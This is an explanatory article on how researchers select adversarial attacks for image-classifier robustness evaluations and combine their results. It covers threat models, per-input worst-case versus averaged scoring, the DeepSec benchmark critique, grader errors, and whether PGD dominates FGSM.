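# Choosing which adversarial attacks to include in a robustness evaluation

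## What an attack measures in a robustness evaluation

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model takes an input the model handles correctly and searches for a small change that makes the model answer wrongly. In a robustness evaluation, researchers run one or more attacks on a set of test inputs and report how often the model's answers stay correct. They have many attacks to choose from. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of some twenty attacks from a single family, those that use the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes as each part of the input changes). Different attacks succeed on different inputs, so the reported figure depends on the attacks as well as the model, and evaluators must choose which attacks to run and how to combine their results. Most research on that choice, like the standard definitions, comes from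 work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an altered input that fools the model. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to notice. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the term exactly. If the classifier $f$ correctly assigns an image $x$ to class $y$, then a second image $x'$ is an adversarial example if it is a valid image, $f(x') \neq y$, and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is at most some limit $\epsilon$.

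That limit is part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide by nine researchers who had built attacks and defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can refute the claim that a model is robust. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The attacker's knowledge can range from the whole model, including all its parameters (a white-box attack), to its outputs alone (a black-box attack). The attacker must also stay within the threat model. An adversarial example beyond the distance a defence claims to withstand may be worth publishing, but it does not refute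 the claim.

For images the permitted change is usually a limit on a norm, a measure of the size of the difference $\delta = x' - x$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use, which all belong to the family

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{j} |\delta_j|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

- The l0 norm, a limiting case of the formula, counts the pixels that differ, however large the differences are.
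- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The l-infinity norm, the limit at the other end, is the largest change to any single pixel value.

Some attacks use l1, the sum of the absolute changes. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker changes three pixels of a grey 28-by-28 image by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The change measures 3 in l0, about 0.24 in l2 and 0.2 in l-infinity. If the attacker instead shifts all 784 pixels by 0.1, the change measures 784, 2.8 and 0.1, which is much larger in l0 and l2 but smaller in l-infinity. For colour images, l0 also needs a counting convention. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while some earlier work counts each colour value separately.

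The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make, and it is meaningful only for a stated norm. Croce and Hein mostly use an l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, which lets each pixel value move up or down by at most eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they use 0.3 of the full range. Nobody claims that these norms match human perception. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited, but defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

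Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks have run. Inputs that it gets wrong without an attack also count as failures. One of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested had undergone adversarial training, or training on attacked images. It classified 87.14% of the 10,000 test images correctly before any attack, and its robust accuracy was 44.04% after four attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Of the 5,596 failures, 1,286 were images that it had misclassified before any attack.

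### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original and confirming that the model mislabels it. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

To put this exactly, let $s^*_i = 1$ if the model classifies every permitted version of input $i$ correctly, and 0 otherwise. The average of $s^*_i$ over the $n$ test inputs is the true robust accuracy. Let $s_{a,i} = 1$ if the model is still correct on the one version that attack $a$ returns. An input with $s^*_i = 1$ survives every attack that keeps to the budget, so $s^*_i$ can never exceed $s_{a,i}$, and therefore

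$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s^*_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{a,i}.$$

The accuracy measured under every attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the inputs tested, but the evaluator cannot tell from that figure how far it is above the true value.

Trying every permitted image would show whether any of them fools the model, but there are far too many to try. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, and at a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, so there are up to 17 to the power of 3,072 candidates. Random sampling doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Attacks therefore guide their search, most often with the gradient.

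How good the search is depends on the model. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes the gradient of the training loss $J$, a measure of the model's error, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

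where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. On a linear model such as logistic regression this is exactly the worst permitted change. Each pixel contributes to the output separately, so pushing each one as far as possible in the harmful direction gives the largest total effect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with an l-infinity budget of 0.25. In that case the upper bound is tight, and the true robust accuracy really is about 1%.

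Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at the starting image describes the model only near that image. One long step can land on a point the model classifies correctly even though other points within the budget would fool it. Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time do better, but they can also fail. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) lists causes including badly chosen settings, too few steps, and gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the adversarial examples in place but distorts the gradients an attack would use to find them.

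An attack's result also depends on its implementation and settings, so a report that an attack failed applies only to the code and settings used. Cinà and colleagues scored each implementation by how close it came to the smallest perturbations that all the tested attacks together had found, with 100% for a perfect match. Under the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code of one attack, Auto-PGD, scored 90.9%, while the version in another software library scored about 26%. The weaker version used five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its fixed allowance of model queries before trying the smaller perturbation budgets. Some implementations also return the last image they tried even when an earlier one was better.

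The resulting errors can be very large. Defensive distillation is a defence that trains a second network on the soft class probabilities of a first. Carlini and Wagner report that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but that their new attacks succeeded on 100% of images. Brendel and colleagues compared the robust accuracy claimed for several defences with the best later results. For distillation on MNIST, with up to 112 changed pixels, the claimed figure was 99.06% and the later one 3.6%. For logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, the figure fell from 27.9% to 0.6%. Croce and Hein's survey suggests that such overestimates are common. They ran the same four attacks, with fixed settings, on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

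A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a given image. Such proofs are hard to obtain for ordinary networks, and they cover only the images they are applied to. Where a proof is available, it limits how far the measured accuracy can be above the true one. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's survey had a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their attacks reduced the measured figure to 93.96%. The true value is therefore somewhere in a gap of 0.64 points, or about 64 images in 10,000. Most models have no useful lower bound, so the evaluator has only the upper bound from the attacks.

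### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

Attack designers set up the search in two ways. A fixed-budget attack takes epsilon as given and looks for the change within it that makes the model's loss $L$ as large as possible:

$$\text{maximise } L(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

A minimum-norm attack insists on a wrong answer and looks for the smallest change that produces one:

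$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to } f(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

In both cases, $x + \delta$ must remain a valid image. A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each input, and authors usually report robust accuracy at the stated budget. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each input, and authors often report the median, which is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the inputs.

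One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, because an input counts as robust at a given budget if the distance found for it is larger. Getting distances from a fixed-budget attack takes repeated runs. Cinà and colleagues start the attack at a small budget, double it until the attack succeeds (or halve it until the attack fails), and then narrow the interval by binary search. Run this way, Auto-PGD, which was designed for fixed budgets, did about as well as the best minimum-norm attacks in several of their comparisons, so the two families differ less in practice than their formulas suggest.

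The distances an attack finds are upper bounds too, since a closer adversarial example may exist. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, Brendel and colleagues measured a median l2 distance of 3.24 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.15 with their own. At an l2 budget of 2, an evaluator would have measured robust accuracy above 50% with the older attack and below 50% with the newer one. On the distilled MNIST model, the two attacks gave nearly equal medians of 1.09 and 1.07. An evaluator who had run only the older attack could not have known whether the newer one would find much closer adversarial examples.

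The table describes ten attacks that recur in this literature. The first eight are gradient-based, and their classifications come from Cinà and colleagues. The other two use no gradients. Square Attack needs the model's score for each class, while Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM).

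| Attack | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed budget | Takes one step of full size along the sign of the gradient |
| BIM | Fixed budget | Repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result to the budget |
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | Fixed budget | Works like BIM, usually from a random starting point within the budget |
| Auto-PGD (APGD) | Fixed budget | Runs PGD with momentum, halves the step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far |
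| DeepFool | Minimum norm | Treats the model as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats |
| JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) | Minimum norm | Changes the few pixels with most influence on the chosen class, until the label flips |
| Carlini-Wagner | Minimum norm | Minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty for failing to fool the model |
| FAB (fast adaptive boundary) | Minimum norm | Approximates the class boundary by a flat surface and seeks the smallest change that crosses it |
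| Square Attack | Fixed budget | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that worsen the model's scores |
| Boundary Attack | Minimum norm | Starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves along the boundary towards the original |

### Several attacks on the same inputs

Once an evaluator has run several attacks, there is more than one way to turn them into a single number. The rule that Carlini and colleagues recommend is the per-input worst case: an input counts as broken if any attack in the set breaks it. With $A$ for the set of attacks and $s_{a,i}$ as before (1 if the model is still correct on input $i$ after attack $a$, otherwise 0), the robust accuracy is

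$$R_{\text{per-input}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in A} s_{a,i}.$$

The alternative is to compute the robust accuracy under each attack separately and report the lowest:

$$R_{\text{lowest average}} = \min_{a \in A} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{a,i}.$$

The formulas differ only in the order of the minimum and the average. (Carlini and colleagues give the recommended rule in two versions that disagree, but their explanation makes the intended one clear.) The per-input figure is never higher than the other, because on every input the minimum over all attacks is at most the result of any single attack. It is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, provided that all the attacks keep to the same threat model, so it is always at least as close to the true value. Computing it requires no extra work beyond recording which inputs each attack broke.

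The gain from combining attacks on each input varies. Carlini and colleagues remark that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-input figure. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model above, Croce and Hein's best single attack left 44.28% accuracy and their four attacks together left 44.04%, a difference of 24 images that the best attack missed and another broke. For another model in the same survey, the figures were 29.10% and 26.93%, a difference of 217 images.

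In this hypothetical example, the model classifies all ten inputs correctly before any attack. Attacks A, B and C share one threat model, and a cross marks each input that an attack causes the model to misclassify.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |
| B | × | × | × | × | | | | | | | 60% |
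| C | | | | | × | × | × | × | | | 60% |

B and C are equally strong on their own, since each leaves 60% of the inputs unbroken. Adding B to an evaluation that already includes A still leaves 40% unbroken, because A breaks every input that B breaks. Adding C instead lowers the figure to 20%, because C breaks inputs 7 and 8, which A could not.

With all three attacks, the per-input worst-case accuracy is 20%. The lowest accuracy under any single attack is 40%, which is what A alone would have given, so running C doesn't change that number. A plain average over the attacks gives 53%. Inputs 9 and 10 survived all three attacks, but an adversarial example may still exist for either.

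## Combining results: worst case or average

The effect of a weak attack depends on the scoring rule. Under per-input worst-case scoring, an extra attack either breaks inputs that the others missed or changes nothing, so the only downside of adding a weak one is the extra computing time. If the evaluator instead averages over the attacks, a weak attack raises the reported robust accuracy and makes the model appear more robust.

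The effect can be large. Croce and Hein ran the same four attacks, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, on three CIFAR-10 models from Pang and colleagues (2020), Wang and Zhang (2019) and Madry and colleagues (2018). The table gives the robust accuracy in per cent. The two Auto-PGD attacks maximise different losses. The average is the mean of the four accuracies.

| Model | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | Average | Per-input worst case |
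|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 31.3 | 0.00 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 48.8 | 26.93 |
| Madry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 46.7 | 44.04 |

Pang and colleagues' model classifies 93.52% of the clean images correctly, but each of two attacks made it misclassify all of those images. An attacker who has either attack therefore always succeeds. The average accuracy of 31.3% across the four attacks describes only the result for an attacker who picks one of them at random and uses no other.

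That average also depends on what else is on the list. Without the first attack it would be 11.9%, and with four more attacks as weak as the first it would be 60.4%. The worst case is 0% every time. In general, if $m$ attacks leave an average robust accuracy of $\bar{R}$ and a new attack on its own leaves $r$, the average changes by

$$\frac{r - \bar{R}}{m+1},$$

so any attack weaker than the current average raises it. This holds even for an attack that finds something new. In the ten-input example above, adding attack C to attack A lowers the per-input worst case from 40% to 20%, but it raises the average from 40% to 50%, because C on its own is weaker than A.

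The choice between average and worst case can also change how models rank. Wang and Zhang's model is slightly ahead of Madry and colleagues' model on average but 17 points behind in the worst case. Its average is higher because two of the four attacks do badly against it, and those two make up half of the average.

An average is appropriate when the defender knows how often attackers choose each attack. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's error under several attacks in more than one way, including an expected error for this case. A company with good records of past attacks might be able to take the weights from those records. A plain average over a software library's list of attacks instead weights each kind by how many attacks of that kind the library happens to contain, which is no substitute for knowing how often attackers use them.

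The worst case also applies when combining results from different papers. *RobustBench* (2020), which presents a public leaderboard of defences, mentions an earlier evaluation in which Dong and colleagues ran several common attacks on five defences. In a few cases they measured higher robustness than the original papers had reported. If the model and threat model are the same, the higher figure adds no information, since both figures are upper bounds on robustness and the lower one is closer to the true value. Carlini and colleagues likewise advise that if a defence's inventors claimed 99% accuracy and later work brought it down to 80%, papers comparing against that defence should quote 80%.

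### The DeepSec benchmark

Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. It included 16 attacks, eight untargeted and eight targeted, and 13 defences. They aimed to evaluate existing methods systematically, and re-implemented them with a common interface to make them comparable. For each defence, they reported the results under each attack and an average, which they called its average security. They marked the defence with the highest average in bold.

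On CIFAR-10 that defence was NAT, a simple form of adversarial training that uses a weak attack. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, replied that the average was the wrong measure because security, unlike ordinary fault tolerance, requires worst-case analysis. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had already found NAT less accurate under attack, by every distortion measure, than the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, which DeepSec had ranked below NAT.

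DeepSec averaged its results over threat models as well as attacks. Carlini worked out that a DeepSec score of 60% describes an attacker who draws a threat model at random (l-infinity with a probability of 50%, l2 with 45% and l0 with 5%), draws one of the attacks studied for that threat model, and then fails 60% of the time. Nobody attacks a system this way, and the weights can also hide complete failure under one threat model. A defence that always failed against l0 attacks but always withstood the others would score 95%.

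Some of the perturbation budgets were too large to define a sensible threat model. On CIFAR-10, DeepSec allowed l-infinity changes of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual limit, and other experiments used budgets as high as 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. In one set of MNIST results, the attacker succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the experiment must have been flawed.

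Carlini then compared four of the attack implementations with other results for MNIST.

| Attack | Success rate in DeepSec | Success rate elsewhere | Where the second figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own implementation, on DeepSec's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | The official implementation |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

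DeepSec gave no error bars, so Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, many of the differences between attacks in DeepSec's results would not be statistically significant, but the gap between 30% and 66% is far too wide to be due to chance.

When results are averaged across attacks, every bug that weakens an attack inflates the defence's score. Under the per-input worst case, a faulty attack does no harm as long as a working one breaks the same inputs. This would have given DeepSec little protection, because all four attacks that Carlini checked, including PGD, were faulty.

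DeepSec's implementation of PGD adversarial training, the method of Madry and colleagues, also had faults. It trained on both clean and attacked images, although the method uses only attacked ones. It also used a small network when the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Carlini suggests that these differences may explain why the method ranked below NAT.

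DeepSec's comparison of two targeted attacks went wrong for a different reason. Both attacks push the image towards the class that the model considers least likely. LLC does this in one step, while its iterative version, ILLC, takes many steps and is much stronger. Against PGD adversarial training, DeepSec listed a success rate of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC. But it tried an adversarial image on a defence only if the image had already fooled the undefended model. LLC had fooled the undefended model on 134 of 1,000 images, and ILLC on all 1,000. LLC therefore fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163. Per-input scoring would have avoided the mistake, because it uses the same inputs for every attack and counts an attack as unsuccessful on an input if it fails at any stage.

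That selection step follows from DeepSec's general design, which is also the target of Carlini's most serious objection. DeepSec produced all its adversarial images on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones. It described this as a white-box evaluation without adaptation to the defence, but even an unadapted white-box attack has to run on the defended model itself. DeepSec actually measured transfer, or how often images made to fool an undefended model also fool a defended one. Transfer is a legitimate measure for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence and cannot query it. Carlini allows that this question might be of some interest and that DeepSec's main results can still serve as an analysis of transfer. But the results don't support the paper's statement that all the defences are more or less effective. According to Carlini, most of the defences had no robustness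 at all against the best attacks then known.

### Attacks outside the stated threat model

DeepSec also tested some defences against attacks outside their stated threat models. The threat model for PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is l-infinity changes below 0.031, but DeepSec also tested the defence against l0 and l1 attacks. Carlini calls this unfair and asks evaluators to say when they go beyond a stated threat model.

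Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack paper should test a defence under the defence's stated threat model. In their example, a defence is claimed to resist l2 changes of size 1.5 or less, and an adversarial example with an l-infinity size below 0.1 does not disprove that claim. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an l2 size of about 5.5, well above the 1.5 limit.

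The rule applies to the altered image, whatever attack produced it. If an l-infinity attack returns an image within an l2 distance of 1.5, that image refutes the claim as well as any other would. An evaluator can therefore include attacks designed for another norm, provided they measure each result in the stated norm and discard those over the limit. Such attacks will usually be weak because they aren't designed to keep that distance small, but adding a weak attack doesn't distort a per-input worst case. Without the distance check, a single attack that exceeds the budget can push the whole result below the true value.

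For defences that claim general robustness, Carlini and colleagues recommend easy tests outside the norm-bounded threat model: random rotations and shifts, common image corruptions, and random noise of increasring strength. These tests measure generality only if the defence was not trained on them.

Real attackers are not bound by the stated limits, so there is also a practical reason to look beyond them. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of advertisements. The paper's test uses six attacks that a defender would probably not have trained on. One keeps to an l1 limit, one warps the image elastically, one works on the compressed form of a JPEG file, and the other three cover the image with artificial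 fog, snow or a striped noise pattern.

Combining such different attacks raises the problem that their sizes are not comparable, since nobody can say how much snow equals an l1 change of a given size. Kang and colleagues use adversarial training as the yardstick. For attack $A$ at size $\epsilon_k$, let $\mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)$ be the best accuracy they could reach by training a standard network against that very attack. The score of model $M$ is then

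$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under the attack. A score of 50 means that the model keeps half the accuracy of networks trained for the purpose. Kang and colleagues chose the six sizes so that the yardstick accuracies roughly match from one attack to the next, because with badly chosen sizes an attack can look artificially weak or strong. The overall figure, mUAR, is the mean of the six scores.

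This is still an average over threat models, and Carlini's objection applies because no attacker picks snow one time in six. But it is easier to defend than DeepSec's average. Each attack represents a different kind of change, so the average does not mix strong and weak attempts at the same kind of change, and the calibration makes the weights less arbitrary. Kang and colleagues also report each attack's score separately.

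Their results show why a single threat model can mislead. They trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with increasing l-infinity budgets. As the training budget rose from 4 to 16, the l-infinity score rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while mUAR fell from 42.3 to 37.5, and then to 31.8 at a budget of 32. Anyone who measured only l-infinity robustness would have taken the stronger training for a clear improvement. Even the best network trained against l2 attacks had an mUAR of 50.7, or about half the accuracy of specialised networks.

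In 2023, Dai and colleagues reused three of these attack types and added six, including colour changes and small shifts in pixel positions. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against all nine types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per model. Like Kang and colleagues, they divided a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a network trained on that attack. They published two leaderboards, one for the average of these ratios and one for the lowest.

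The leaderboards rank the models very differently. The top three by lowest ratio are fourth, fifth and sixth by average, and they have the lowest accuracy on clean images. The best average is 67.76 out of 100, but no model's lowest ratio is above 3.30, which means that every model does worse than random guessing under some attack.

Dai and colleagues tracked a model through training and found that its average ratio mostly rose while its lowest ratio fell. The lowest ratio within each attack type rose for every type except elastic warping. A single attack type can therefore determine the worst case over a broad set, and a reader who sees only that number would not learn that the model had improved against the other types.

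Dai and colleagues also combine results differently at different levels. One of their threat models, based on a learned measure of visual similarity, has two attacks, and they count a model as correct on an input only if it withstands both. They take averages and minimums only across attack types and strengths. In general, it seems right to take the per-input worst case over attacks that share a threat model first, then report a separate figure for each threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand all the threat models at once, it should also be tested on the per-input worst case across all of them. That figure can be lower than any on the leaderboards, since the lowest ratio comes from one attack at a time and different attacks may break different images.

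### False successes

The per-input worst case assumes that every recorded success is real. This is easy to ensure with a fixed image classifier, since the evaluator can measure the distance and check the label. It is harder when a human or automated grader has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, or whether an image under heavy artificial snow still shows what it showed before. Kang and colleagues set a maximum size for each attack partly for this reason, stopping where the images begin to confuse people.

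Suppose that the grader wrongly records a success with probability $q$ each time an attack has failed, and that these errors are independent. After $m$ failed attacks on an input, the chance that the evaluator nevertheless counts it as broken is

$$1 - (1-q)^m.$$

If each attack is wrongly counted as successful on 2% of the inputs the model withstands, and these errors are independent, a worst-case score wrongly counts 2% of withstood inputs as failures with one attack, about 8% with four and about 30% with 18. A model that truly withstands all 18 attacks on half of the inputs will then have a measured robust accuracy of about 35%. This figure is no longer an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and every added attack, however weak, lowers it further. An average is less sensitive to these errors, which lower it by 2% of its true value however many attacks are included. However, averaging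 does not correct the distortions that weak attacks cause.

Re-testing each recorded success is the simplest way to reduce false successes. If the evaluator counts an input as broken only when a second, independent judgement confirms the success, the false-success rate per attack falls from 2% to 0.04%, and the chance of at least one false success over 18 attacks falls from about 30% to 0.7%. The extra work is moderate because only the recorded successes need a second look. Re-testing discards some real successes, because a grader who recognises 90% of them will confirm only 81% twice. It also relies on the errors being independent. If an automated grader misreads a certain kind of reply in the same way each time, asking it again won't correct the error, and the evaluator needs a different grader or a person.

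A control run can help estimate how much grader errors inflate the worst-case failure rate. The evaluator passes unaltered inputs through the same grader 18 times and counts how many are marked as broken at least once. If 30% are, a 30% drop under 18 attacks is no evidence against the model. This works only to the extent that the grader makes the same errors on unaltered inputs as on attacked ones, which is not guaranteed.

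Randomized models raise a similar problem. Some defences add noise or choose among several networks on each run, so the model may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. An attack that found nothing useful can then succeed by chance, and adding more attacks makes this more likely.

Whether a success that depends on the model's randomness is false depends on the threat model. If a model mislabels an image in 2% of runs, an attacker with one attempt will almost always fail, but one with 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding. The evaluator should therefore run each adversarial image many times, report how often it works, and compare this with the error rate on the unaltered image. Carlini and colleagues add that authors should state what the attacker knows about the randomness. They also suggest testing the attack with the random choice fixed at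 one value. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty.

Croce and Hein evaluated random defences by averaging over repeated runs. At each step, their gradient attacks followed the average of 20 gradients computed at the same point, and Square Attack kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the model. They left out FAB for three of the six models because it returns images so close to the class boundary that a small variation in the model is likely to make the attack fail. For each image, they then used the attack that had done best on average over five runs. On a defence by Wang and colleagues (2019), the best single attack reduced accuracy to 48.81% and the combination reduced it to 45.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points.

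Picking the better attack for each image can introduce a smaller bias of its own if the evaluator uses the same runs to choose the attack and to score it. If the model labels an image correctly in 80% of runs under either of two attacks, the lower of the two five-run averages will be about 70% on average, because the averages vary by chance and the evaluator always takes the lower one. Part of the 3.25-point gap on Wang and colleagues' defence could come from this effect, and part from attacks that really succeed on different images. Choosing the attack on one set of runs and scoring it on a fresh set would remove the bias.

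## When one attack makes another unnecessary

Under per-input worst-case scoring, the only drawback of including a weak attack is the computing time it takes. The evaluator can save that time if a stronger attack breaks every input the weak one would break. Researchers often call one attack stronger than another, but this can mean several things, and only some of them justify leaving out the weaker attack.

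### Four meanings of "stronger"

Attack A dominates attack B on a given model and set of inputs if A breaks every input that B breaks. With $s_{a,i}$ as before (1 if the model is still correct on input $i$ after attack $a$, otherwise 0), this means

$$s_{A,i} \le s_{B,i} \quad \text{for every input } i.$$

Then $s_{A,i}$ is always the smaller of the two values, so removing B does not change the per-input worst case. In the ten-input example above, attack A dominates B but not C.

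The word "stronger" can stand for any of four claims:

- A is stronger on average if it leaves a lower robust accuracy than B.
- A is stronger on every input if it dominates B.
- A is stronger on every model if it dominates B whatever model the evaluator tests, including models that nobody has built yet.
- A is stronger at equal cost if it does better when both attacks may make the same number of queries to the model. A query here is one forward pass, which computes the output, or one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

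Most published comparisons support only the claim about averages, which doesn't show whether the stronger attack makes the weaker one unnecessary. If A leaves a share $r_A$ of the inputs unbroken and B leaves a larger share $r_B$, the share that survives both can be anything from $\max(0,\, r_A + r_B - 1)$ to $r_A$. With 40% and 60%, the range is 0% to 40%. On a CIFAR-10 model by Kim and Wang (2020), Croce and Hein found that FAB was the strongest of their four attacks, leaving 35.41% accuracy. The other three still broke 119 images that FAB had missed.

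Dominance also depends on the settings. For example, A may dominate B at a budget of 8/255 but not at 4/255. For minimum-norm attacks, a stricter version of dominance covers all budgets at once by requiring A to find a distance no larger than B's on every input.

An evaluator has to run both attacks on a model to observe that A dominates B, so the observation saves no computation on that model. To leave B out of the next evaluation, the evaluator needs a reason to expect the same result on a new model. The safest reason is that A's search includes B's. For example, ten runs of PGD from different random starts dominate the first of those runs, because its result is one of the ten. The benefit can be tiny. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that an ImageNet classifier had 43.46% accuracy after PGD with one random start and 43.43% with ten. Ten starts take ten times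 as much computation, so this kind of dominance does not make an attack stronger for the same amount of computation.

### FGSM and PGD

Where FGSM takes one step of full size $\epsilon$, PGD takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right).$$

Under the l-infinity norm, $P$ clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range. The starting point $x^{(0)}$ is either the original image or a random point within the budget.

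PGD is a more careful version of FGSM, but it is guaranteed to break whatever FGSM breaks only if it reaches the exact image FGSM would return and keeps a misclassified image once it has found one. Starting from the original image with $\alpha = \epsilon$ meets the first condition, because the first step is then the FGSM step. Usual settings don't meet it. For example, Wong and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models with 50 steps of 2/255 from random starts, at a budget of 8/255.

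A made-up model with a single pixel as input shows how small steps can make PGD miss an error that FGSM finds. The budget is 1, and the model errs only when the pixel changes by more than 0.8. The loss rises until the change reaches 0.35, falls until 0.6 and then rises again. FGSM follows the initial rise in loss, jumps to 1 and succeeds. PGD with steps of 0.1 climbs to 0.4, where the loss is falling, so it steps back and keeps alternating between 0.3 and 0.4. If the model instead errs only between 0.4 and 0.6 and the loss peaks at 0.5, PGD succeeds and FGSM jumps past the error.

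The second condition also has a problem, because some attacks keep the image with the highest loss, which may not be misclassified. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. If the model gives the correct class 40% and a wrong class 45%, it misclassifies the image, and the loss is 0.92. If there are ten classes and the model gives the correct one 30% and each of the others about 8%, it classifies the image correctly, but the loss is higher, at 1.20.

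Auto-PGD comes closer to containing FGSM. Its first step has size $2\epsilon$, so if it starts from the original image, clipping brings it to the FGSM image. From a random start, the first step also takes every pixel to the edge of the budget, but it uses the gradient signs at the random point, which may differ from those at the original image. An evaluator can guarantee that PGD covers FGSM by adding the FGSM image to the candidates that PGD checks. For PGD with 50 steps and ten starts, this adds one gradient computation to 500.

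Without that addition, only experiments can show that PGD is the stronger attack. The clearest evidence comes from models trained on FGSM images. Wong and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 networks this way, varying the starting point and the step size, and attacked them with PGD at a budget of 8/255.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
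| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

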